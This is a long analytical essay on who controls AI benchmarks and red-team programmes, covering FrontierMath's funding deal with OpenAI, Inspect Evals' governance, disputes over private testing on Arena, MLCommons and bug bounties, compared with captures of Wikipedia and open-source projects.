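Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, publishes a large collection of benchmark results for researchers, practitioners and policymakers. For two of its tests, GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics), it adapted code from Inspect Evals, the repository where anyone may submit a test. An official can therefore look up a score that was produced using a volunteer's code. Other publishers bring Epoch's results to a wider public. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), for example, charts Epoch's scores on another mathematics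 benchmark.

Small details of the code that runs a benchmark can change a model's score. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55 per cent. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings, which benchmark operators often don't publish. A few weaker models scored below the 25 per cent that random guessing would earn, because they answered in the wrong format and the code gave them no credit. Neither case shows any sign of cheating. But if ordinary choices can move a score by ten points, someone who controlled those choices could probably move one by several points without arousing suspicion. Epoch makes this harder by publishing its code and many of the models' answers.

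Buyers and regulators act on such scores, so a high one can be worth a lot of money. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. By comparison, packing the Swedish OOXML committee cost about $52,000. Investors also value the company behind Arena highly.

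A benchmark loses its value as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express how well a question separates the best models as

discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for instance by leaking into training data. The function φ peaks when difficulty matches ability, so a question that all the leading models get right, or all get wrong, is nearly useless. As models improve, the ranking comes to depend on a few very hard questions, and anyone wanting to change it would need to control only those.

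The same process limits how long control of a benchmark is worth having. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models surpassed human performance within 18 months. The Croatian group kept control for about a decade, and its article on Jasenovac remained just as useful to nationalists throughout. Few benchmarks would still distinguish the best models from one another after that long. Control of an organisation that keeps writing new benchmarks would stay valuable for longer.

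### Where laws and company policies rely on tests

Scores matter most when a government has to act on them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the Act requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but the article doesn't name any, so Branford and Kraft slightly overstate the Act when they write that it requires all three to be benchmarked.

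Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

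Developers' safety frameworks depend on evaluations too. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI chooses the tests and judges the results. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for a danger such as biological weapons must have sufficient safeguards before release.

Esposito and Zhang warn that regulation in the EU and the UK depends "at some level" on valid benchmarks. They are probably right, but there is no sign that any of these laws, bills or policies makes a community-run test decisive. Governments and developers control the tests that matter most, and a faction of volunteers could not gain control of those tests through votes.

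Community tests could still have an indirect effect. An official who needs a test quickly may start from public code, as Epoch did, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped launch Inspect Evals. If regulators named particular public benchmarks in their rules, control of those benchmarks would become much more valuable.

### Who might want control

Developers have the most obvious motive, and Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena showed that at least one would go to some trouble for a better ranking. A developer that controlled the rules could raise its model's ranking without changing the model. Suppose model A scores 80 per cent in mathematics and 40 per cent in programming, while model B scores 50 and 60. A leads by 60 to 55 if the benchmark weights the subjects equally, but B leads by 57 to 52 if its developer persuades the organisers to give programming 70 per cent of the weight.

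Esposito and Zhang include this kind of influence in their model. A company can try to shift weight towards questions that suit it, and it gains more from doing so when more depends on the scores and when the organisers are easier to sway. Leaving a question out has the same effect as giving it no weight. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper's data concern what experts earn on a recruitment platform. The model therefore explains why a developer might try to influence a benchmark, but the paper doesn't show how often developers do.

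A rival could gain by choosing test questions that a competitor's model gets wrong. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two equally able models that each solve half of all tasks. On a test made up only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails, the first would score 100% and the second 0%. They see a milder version in *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which put those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer. The organisers did this to make the test hard, but a rival could use the same method to make a competitor look worse.

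A government might want its own country's models to look capable or a foreign competitor's to look unsafe, though this is conjecture. Governments can set up their own tests, as the UK has, so they have less need to infiltrate anyone else's.

An ideological faction would have the motive closest to the Croatian group's. It might want a benchmark to measure or ignore political bias, or the risk of AI escaping human control. Safety benchmarks would give it many chances to push its views, because their makers have to decide what counts as harm. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Another pointed out that stereotypes vary by region.

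Li and colleagues also cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks. For 94 per cent of them, the makers disclosed uncertainty about how to label items. Benchmark makers often deal with this by dropping borderline cases. A faction that decided which cases were borderline could drop the ones it disliked, and to outsiders this would look like routine quality control. Nobody has documented a faction doing this to a safety benchmark, but the Croatian group did something similar when it decided which sources on Jasenovac were reliable.

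There is better evidence that one group's definition can spread through the field. The benchmark RealToxicityPrompts uses an automated scorer, Perspective API, to determine whether a model's text is toxic. According to Branford and Kraft, this became the accepted standard despite the scorer's known biases, and other researchers built it into larger collections of tests. The scorer's definition reached those collections without any faction taking them over.

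### The FrontierMath agreement

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

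Epoch AI explained the terms the following month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

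Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received it only in time for the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work or who would see it. Epoch admitted that the contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically.

OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. One of its researchers said publicly that the company had not used them to guide o3's development. A contributor to the benchmark replied to Epoch's assurances by asking how anyone could check. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it, by running it privately as often as it likes and keeping whichever changes to a model raise the score.

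There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine but would not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, apparently by someone at Epoch, the smaller o3-mini scored 11 per cent in Epoch's own test. OpenAI had announced two figures for that model, one of 10 per cent or less and one of at least 25 per cent. The commenter suggested possible explanations for the higher figure that don't require leaked answers: extra computing power, tools, or a majority vote among many attempts.

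The agreement made OpenAI's scores hard to trust, and so hard to compare with other companies' scores. But Epoch could still compare those other companies' models with one another, because none of the companies had the answers. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they conclude that behaviour of this kind "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

OpenAI had influence as a sponsor, not through a takeover by members. It obtained its position by contract before the benchmark was public. It did not rise through the project or replace anyone in charge, and it could not have packed a vote because the mathematicians had none. Epoch ran its own tests and decided what to publish about them, but OpenAI controlled the important rule about who could see the problems. The case is more like Freenode than Croatian Wikipedia because the power came from ownership.

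Secrecy also made OpenAI's access more valuable. Test-makers hide their questions to keep them out of training data, but Wohnig and colleagues point out that a private test leaves authority with whoever runs it. They have an interest in making this argument because they are promoting PeerBench, their own community-governed alternative. The FrontierMath case supports them, because outsiders could not inspect most of its problems or check who had seen them.

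### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI acknowledges in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". It promises to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access, and disclose funding proactively.

Its later projects mostly fit these promises. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, gave a grant for a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. Epoch offers access to the checking programs for a fee and commits in its announcement of the collection, *FrontierMath*, to granting access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". Epoch AI's *Our Funding* also lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, another philanthropic funder, in October 2026 alone. This money makes Epoch less dependent on AI companies, though a donor of that size could have influence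 of its own.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, went further and made both the problems and the test code public. The 68 problems were still unsolved in August 2026, and models had to submit proofs that a computer could check, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to see. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of the problems, and the four other models solved none. Someone still has to choose the problems. Bloom did this alone and calls the choice "a very personal and subjective judgement".

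The original agreement still has effects. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still stated that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the benchmark. That June, Epoch had addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. By then, people had been quoting FrontierMath scores for more than a year and a half. A developer that could read the solutions might have learned which wrong answers would earn a point, although nothing suggests that OpenAI did.

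### Whether developers use public benchmarks

Influencing a benchmark is worth the effort only if someone pays attention to the result, and interviews by Li and colleagues suggest that developers often don't. The participants who worked in industry said they did not use published benchmarks to evaluate the safety of their companies' systems. They relied on internal tests, which drew on red-teaming, records of user activity, and user complaints and comments. One described these tests as an ecosystem that "constantly adapts". By contrast, only one of the five participants regularly updated a published benchmark.

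The five people in Li and her colleagues' study can't represent a whole industry. The researchers found them through professional contacts and social media, and four of them worked in industry at the time. They specialised in subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so their experience may not hold for tests of hacking or biological weapons, which matter more to governments and in developers' safety frameworks. But Li and her colleagues also cite earlier interviews in which people who use benchmarks often considered the benchmarks insufficient for making decisions.

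Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks still confer power. A laboratory with the best score wins praise, downloads, citations and trust, and other researchers then direct their work towards the same test. Anyone can publish an alternative, but few alternatives become standards, and a researcher who refuses to compete on the established ones may suffer professionally. This power does not depend on the quality of the test. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half had either a contested definition of what they measured or none.

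Both accounts can be right, because a company can ignore a public benchmark when deciding whether to release a model and still quote the score in its advertising. One of the people Li and colleagues interviewed thought that companies often developed and publicised safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Similarly, Croatian Wikipedia kept its value despite public warnings about it, because it still had a large audience to influence.

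The interviews suggest that a captor would have less to gain. Control of a popular public benchmark could improve a developer's reputation or damage a rival's, but it would seldom decide whether a company released a dangerous model, because the company uses its own tests to make that decision. Branford and Kraft's argument also applies mainly to a few prominent benchmarks. Many others are more like the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia, which nationalists had little reason to control. One interviewee had put a safety benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether anyone used it.

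## Who decides in shared benchmark projects, and under what rules

An ordinary editor on Croatian Wikipedia could become an administrator only by getting on well with the existing ones, and had no rule to cite when an administrator behaved badly. Asking five questions would have exposed both problems: who may contribute, who may become a decision-maker, what binds the decision-makers, who can remove them, and where people can appeal. The table gives short answers for three AI projects. Inspect Evals is the shared repository of tests, Arena is the leaderboard based on visitors' votes, and MLCommons is an industry consortium best known for benchmarks of computer speed.

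| Question | Inspect Evals | Arena | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may contribute? | Anyone can report faults or propose a listing; only approved people can change the code | Anyone can vote; developers supply models | Organisations that join or enter results |
| Who may become a decision-maker? | People the maintaining organisation takes on | Company staff | Representatives of member organisations |
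| What binds them? | Few published rules | A policy the company can change | Bylaws and benchmark rules |
| Who can remove them? | The maintaining organisation | The company | The organisations that sent them |
| Where do appeals go? | To the maintainers | To the company | To a committee that includes rival entrants |

### How Inspect Evals took in volunteers

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect AI, its software for running tests on models, in May 2024. The Inspect Evals repository started that month as a set of example tests, according to its *About the Register*. It formally launched in November with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. From January 2025 the AI Security Institute paid Arcadia Impact to manage the project.

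*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes, from the maintainers' side, how volunteers did much of the early work in five-week cohorts. One project manager supervised five to ten engineers. Each volunteer took a published test and wrote a plan for converting it to run on Inspect. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan, and later the code. People outside the cohorts could pick a test from a public list of requests and submit their own version.

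A converted test was supposed to give leading models scores within 5 per cent of the published results. To save money, contributors often ran only 10 to 20 per cent of the questions, or spent at most $100. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and can miss rare problems. These checks are good at catching broken code. But a deliberate shift of two or three points could pass as an honest discrepancy, though nobody has reported one.

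The maintainers also chose which tests to include. Their *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to tests from major AI companies, credible academic groups and well-known safety organisations. It generally discourages tests that one person designed alone and that have not been published or adopted elsewhere. This policy keeps out a lot of poor work, but it also makes it easier for a company whose models face the tests to get a test accepted than for an unknown critic.

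### Too few people to check one another

A volunteer could gain real authority on Inspect Evals, at least in its early days. In a funding appeal from autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact described an engineer who joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and became the project's main senior engineer in January 2025. Arcadia Impact hired the engineer for that role without an election by contributors.

The institute's contract for September to November 2025 was worth £53,000 and paid for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff on the project, down from 1.5. Arcadia Impact had asked for 3. It estimated that the project would have at most two-thirds of the engineering hours needed to answer submissions and bug reports on time. Donors then covered the $50,000 it wanted to get through the autumn, and two of them said a larger funder should take over.

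Understaffing also made xz Utils vulnerable. Users of Inspect Evals complained about slow replies, though there is no sign that any had bad intentions. The maintainers responded by promising a first reply to submissions within three days. Inspect Evals was better protected than xz Utils because it had several paid engineers and institutional users, but it faced the same pressure to review code quickly.

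The staff also had close ties to organisations with a stake in the tests. The new technical lead had spent 20 months at the institute, which was both the main funder and a major user. One part-time engineer also worked under contract for Anthropic, whose models the tests measure. Arcadia Impact disclosed both ties, and nothing suggests that either affected a test. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Larger projects pass disputed decisions to someone without a stake in them, but that is difficult with so few people.

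Code that these few people approved could spread widely. A member of the institute's staff said in the appeal that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the code in Inspect Evals. But many users at the British and American agencies ran their own quality checks on the code before using it. Arcadia Impact treated these checks as wasted effort, which they mostly were, but they might also catch deliberate tampering that the maintainers had missed.

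### The move to a register

On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. The maintainers said tests must give the same results over time, which was difficult with more than 120 tests in one package because the software one test needed could conflict with what another needed. They also said that checking every submission thoroughly created "unreasonable amounts of friction". Most quality checks no longer determine whether the maintainers list a test, but their results help users decide whether to trust it.

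The register leaves less for anyone to capture. An author who quarrels with the maintainers may lose a listing but keeps the test, and people who already use it care less about the maintainers' opinion of it. But every outside repository has its own maintainer, and some of them probably work alone, as Lasse Collin did on xz Utils. The register limits the danger of a takeover by linking to one fixed version of the code. If someone takes over the author's account and changes the test, people who follow the register's instructions still get the old version until a reviewer accepts an update.

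Software makes the first decision about each submission. According to Inspect Evals' user guide for the register, basic checks that nobody can waive confirm that the code is public, the version is fixed and nobody else has used the name. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then reads the code to see whether the test can run, fits its description and contains anything dangerous, such as instructions that steal passwords. A maintainer can override any of Claude's objections, including those about security. Authors can dispute an objection by posting a command that alerts the maintainers.

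This is a sensible way to correct an AI model's mistakes, but it doesn't help an author who thinks the maintainers are being unfair, because the maintainers also hear the appeal. The same weakness was much worse on Croatian Wikipedia, where administrators could delete complaints about themselves. On Inspect Evals, a maintainer overrides an objection by commenting on the submission, which leaves a record, and a rejected author can publish the test elsewhere.

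### AI-written submissions and the closing door

In May 2026 the maintainers still welcomed corrections to existing tests from anyone. By 23 November, when they released *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), they accepted code changes only from contributors they had approved in advance. Everyone else can report a problem and upload records of test runs that demonstrate it. The release notice gives no reason for the change and no criteria for approval.

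AI-written submissions are a plausible reason, since they have led other projects to do much the same. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (2026), ezyang writes that many open-source projects say they are overwhelmed by poor AI-written code. Some now refuse all outside contributions, and others ban offenders quickly. Writing a change used to take enough effort to discourage people who cared little about a project. An AI agent can now write one in minutes, but a maintainer still has to read it.

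*Vouch* (Willison, 2026) describes a tool that the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto built to deal with this. Strangers cannot contribute until someone in the project vouches for them, and people who behave very badly can be "denounced" and blocked. Each project decides who can vouch and on what grounds. This resembles the sponsor system that Freeman criticised, but the tool at least puts the sponsorship in writing, so others can see who let whom in. If the people who can vouch are all friends, they could still use it to keep critics out.

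Another approach is to set requirements for submissions that anyone can meet. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* gives the example of AutoGPT, an open-source project whose maintainers told AI agents that they would automatically close any submission that ignored the project's template. The agents began following the template before the maintainers had to enforce the rule. The maintainers gave people who didn't follow it more leeway. One project's experience is thin evidence, and an agent can fill in a template perfectly while submitting useless code, but this approach doesn't require contributors to know the right people.

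Inspect Evals had recommended coding agents in its contribution guide, provided that a person reviewed and tested their code before submission. In *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for the agents, it told them to submit only drafts and not to reply directly to human reviewers. The maintainers did not mention AI-written submissions among their reasons for creating the register in May.

They may have changed their minds by November, or they may have been responding to a shortage of reviewers that dated back to at least 2025. They may also have decided that, once AI can easily write a fix, a stranger's proof that a fault exists is more useful than an attempt to fix it. Their request for records of test runs fits this last explanation best, though it doesn't rule out the others.

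Restricting who can contribute is likely to affect who can gain authority later. The volunteer who became the main engineer in 2025 did so by working on the code. Anyone taking the same path in December 2026 would first need approval from the people already in charge. Projects usually recruit their officers from their contributors, so a project that restricts contributions may gradually lose its bureaucratic openness too.

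### Inspect Evals in the Wikipedia model

By the conditions Kharazian and colleagues identified, Inspect Evals now has fairly closed access to authority. It has many written rules, but nearly all apply to contributors. Its guides contain no procedure for appointing or removing maintainers, just as Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators contained none for administrators. If the project governed itself, this combination would put it at or near the highest risk of capture.

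Inspect Evals' maintainers work for an organisation that can replace them, and that organisation needs money from funders who can withdraw it. Croatian Wikipedia's administrators had no such employer. A group that wanted lasting control of Inspect Evals would therefore have to win over the organisation or its funders as well as the maintainers. This probably reduces the risk of capture to moderate, but it also makes the project's safety depend heavily on its owner, as Freenode's did.

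Ownership is the least clear part. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, had replaced Arcadia Impact as the maintainer by November 2026, but the software package still listed the AI Security Institute as its author. The project's guides do not explain who chose Generality Labs, whether the institute still pays for the work, or which of the two would decide if they disagreed. A contributor worried about the maintainers' conduct would need this information to know whom to approach.

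### Arena becomes a company

Researchers and students at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. It became a separate company in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025). The company, then called LMArena, promised that the leaderboard would "stay neutral, open, and accessible to everyone".

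Investors have valued the company more highly each time it has raised money. Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm led the first round. By October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), the valuation had reached $3.1 billion. Annualized revenue was then more than $100 million, up from $30 million in January. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the revenue to a paid evaluation service.

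Model developers are likely customers for such a service, so Arena has a financial reason to keep them happy. It also has a reason to be fair, because its ranking would soon lose most of its value if nobody believed it. Visitors have little influence over how the company balances the two, beyond choosing to stop voting.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed criticism of Arena, concerns practices that began while Arena was still an academic project. Several of the researchers who wrote it worked at Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks. In 2024 they noticed that one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer comparisons than models from commercial rivals. When they asked Arena why, they learned that some developers were testing several versions of a model in private. They disclosed this history, and their co-authors included academics at Princeton,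 Stanford and other universities.

The team assembled records of about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. It also collected about 5,800 comparisons directly from the site between January and March 2025 and used them to identify unreleased models running under false names. Meta had 27, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta's total was 43 including the versions on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The team found none from academic laboratories.

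Testing many versions and publishing only the best raises a score even if the versions are identical. Visitors' votes contain some random variation, so a few copies will be lucky. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ points, then on average

best score = true score + c × σ

Here c is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. A margin of error of ±20 points, roughly what the Cohere team got for its own entries, means σ is about 10. The luckiest of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high.

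The researchers tried this on a small scale by secretly entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They then entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena responded to the criticisms point by point. It said the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores didn't really differ. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. The researchers knew the copies were identical and objected that a developer could keep the luckier score.

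Arena was more persuasive about the size of the advantage. The researchers had suggested, based on a simulation, that private testing could add about 100 points, but Arena pointed out that this figure depended on how much they had assumed the versions would vary. The published paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena itself estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said that even this would disappear as new votes came in.

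New votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. If the versions really differ, a developer that tests 27 of them can keep the one that voters like best, and that advantage lasts. Arena approves of this because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it does depends on how closely voters' preferences match what people need from a model, and the version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned to appeal to voters is a reason to doubt that the match is close.

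The two sides also disagreed about favouritism. Arena said any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for, and that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two or three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers had counted four from Cohere on the main leaderboard, all part of their experiment. Arena's figure included image models, which may explain some of the difference. Its figures weaken the claim that it turned Cohere away. But when developers learn about an offer only by asking, those with good contacts have an advantage, and Arena's promise to state the rule explicitly suggests the written policy had not been clear.

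One dispute was largely about definitions. Arena objected to a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8 per cent of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent. In the paper's figures, fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent of the data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download though their makers may keep other parts secret, received another 29.7 per cent. Together they received 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure. Google and OpenAI still received about a fifth of the data each. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

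Developers value this data because they can train on it. The researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and compared them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions. The model won 23.5 per cent of comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9 per cent when Arena data made up 70 per cent of the mixture. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, not human votes. The researchers cite a very high correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but training for one of them might weaken it. The experiment is good evidence that the data is useful, but it doesn't reliably show how many places a developer would gain on Arena itself.

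None of this is evidence of governance capture. The researchers thought that some problems might have built up gradually, as overstretched organisers made design choices and concessions to large developers. Arena's change to a company can't have caused the practices, because the private tests the researchers counted came before it. A few developers seem to have benefited without needing to control Arena's decisions, because they asked for more and had more models to test.

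### What Arena changed

The table compares the five changes the researchers recommended with the policy that Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* set out in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Developers see the results for unreleased models privately and can withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several versions, subject to capacity |
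| Retire the same share of commercial and open models | No such rule |
| Choose comparisons to reduce uncertainty quickly | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena accepted the recommendation about disclosure but kept the freedoms that mattered most to developers. The list of retired models is an improvement, because the researchers had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena had officially retired only 47.

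Some other new rules also limit developers. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or suppress the score. A developer that wants an early score published at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if this proves false. This requirement would have directly addressed the problem in the Llama 4 affair. Privately tested models now carry a "preliminary" score until they receive enough new votes after release. Arena's 2025 proposal set the threshold at 2,000 votes but applied only to developers that had tested more than ten versions. The current rule applies to all developers and doesn't specify a number.

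Arena has published its ranking software and part of its data, and since July 2025 it has kept a log of changes to its method. Outsiders can use these to check much of the arithmetic and look for signs of vote rigging, but not to see how many private versions a developer tried or how the rejected ones scored. The Cohere team had to collect its own sample to discover the 27 versions.

In the Wikipedia model's terms, Arena has formal rules and closed access to authority, a combination that Kharazian and colleagues rate as a moderate risk when a project is worth controlling. But Arena's rules are weaker than Serbian Wikipedia's because the company can rewrite the rules that bind it. Serbian editors could remove an administrator who ignored the policy, whereas if Arena ignored its own policy, a developer could complain, as Cohere's researchers did, and hope that bad publicity would persuade the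 company to change course.

### MLCommons gives competitors a vote

MLCommons gives the companies it measures a formal share of power. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that companies and universities started in 2018 to compare how fast computers train and run AI models. In December 2020 it became a non-profit association with more than 50 founding members. The founding board included people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, along with a Harvard professor. Working groups drawn largely from the members write the benchmarks' rules.

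Companies run the MLPerf tests on their own machines and submit the results. Before publication, they examine one another's submissions and can object to any that break the rules. A chip maker has the expertise to catch a rival cheating and a strong reason to do so. The mix of political views among Serbian Wikipedia's administrators seems to have provided a similar check.

Rivals are less likely to protect the public from something that suits all the rivals. No entrant has much reason to propose a test on which every company would do badly. The association's university members are freer to propose one, but a working group depends on companies to enter its benchmarks.

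When the members are organisations, a company can't win a vote with sockpuppets, but it could still get allies to join, as happened on the Swedish OOXML committee. Waiting periods and attendance requirements would make this slower and more expensive. They wouldn't limit the influence of large companies that had belonged from the start and could afford to send people to every meeting.

The arrangement faces a harder test in AILuminate, a benchmark that MLCommons introduced in 2024 to grade how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. Engineers from rival firms can usually agree on how long a computer took to finish a task, but they have more room to disagree about whether an answer is harmful. All developers would also benefit from lenient grading. Competition between them therefore offers less protection than it does for MLPerf, and more depends on members who don't sell AI models.

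MLCommons would probably count as low risk under Kharazian and colleagues' model, because it has formal rules and any organisation that qualifies can join and seek influence. But they designed the model to explain how a minority takes control of a community from everyone else. At MLCommons, the companies with the most to gain helped write the original rules, so they could bias a benchmark in their favour without a takeover.

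## Red-team networks and competitions

Unlike members of MLCommons, who share control of their tests, most red-teamers probe a model that someone else owns, under rules that its developer or a contest organiser wrote.

### Who selects, judges and pays

Some developers keep a list of outside experts. In 2023 OpenAI invited specialists in fields such as chemistry and child safety to apply for its Red Teaming Network. It planned to choose suitable members for each project, so some might work as little as five hours a year. Applications closed that December.

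Bug bounties pay people who report faults. Anthropic runs a public one for its infrastructure and code through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Other bounties, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), are open only to selected people. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get past the model's safeguards on all five biology safety questions.

Competitions are more open. Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, runs them on its Arena platform, which is separate from the leaderboard of the same name. Its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 in prizes in March and April 2025.

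| Question | OpenAI's expert network | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's public bounty | Gray Swan's 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects participants? | OpenAI | OpenAI, from a vetted list and new applicants | Nobody, apart from sanctions rules | Nobody; anyone can register |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gray Swan |
| Who judges a finding? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | AI judges, with appeals to government experts |
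| Who pays? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | The UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Who may publish? | OpenAI; members sign confidentiality agreements | OpenAI; participants sign confidentiality agreements | Researchers, once Anthropic confirms in writing | Participants, 30 days after the contest |

The contest divided these powers more than the developers' own programmes did. Experts from the British and American government institutes heard the appeals, and none of them worked for a company whose model was being tested. Gray Swan doesn't always involve outsiders this much. For a small contest later in 2025 at DEF CON, a hacker convention, its own staff and invited experts decided appeals, with no further review.

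DEF CON has also hosted much larger public exercises. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people there tested models from eight companies. The volunteer group AI Village and its partners organised the event with White House support. The next year's event was more formal. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), participants received a written description of the model's purpose and the faults in scope, and an independent panel settled disputes about their reports.

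Governments have recruited from the public too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an online exercise in late 2024 that NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence opened to all US residents. Singapore's government ran another on cultural and linguistic bias, covering nine countries. Open recruitment brings in people whom a developer might not think to invite, but the organisers still decide what participants test.

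### Why members have little to seize

The group that took over Croatian Wikipedia gained the power to appoint officers, block critics and decide which sources were acceptable. In a developer's red-team programme, the developer's employees already hold the equivalent powers. Members don't hold elections. Even if one group dominated the membership, it could not approve or publish findings, and the developer could stop inviting its members.

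The conditions Kharazian and colleagues identified are of little use for judging the risk of a takeover in such a programme, because the participants in a red-team network never controlled its rules, so a minority of them has no such control to take. The programme looks dangerous by those conditions because outsiders cannot rise to authority and most of the rules bind the participants. Anthropic can change its bounty policy whenever it likes, though the old version still applies to faults already reported. Problems are more likely to come from the people who already run the programme.

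### Problems that need no takeover

A developer could choose red-teamers who are unlikely to embarrass it. OpenAI's criteria for its network included enthusiasm for AI safety and "No conflicts of interest". These would reasonably exclude a rival's employee, but they are vague enough that they could also be used to exclude a persistent critic. There is no evidence that OpenAI used them this way.

Some evidence suggests that personal contacts affect who gets into red-team programmes. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports "a strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing back. This resembles the sponsorship that Freeman described in the women's movement, where newcomers needed a friend who was already an insider.

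The evidence comes from informal conversations among Longpre, his co-authors and their colleagues, who acknowledge that they were an unrepresentative sample. It shows what they believed about access in early 2024. That companies preferred agreeable people is an inference, and the paper also suggests a more innocent explanation, that the companies had too few staff to deal with the applications.

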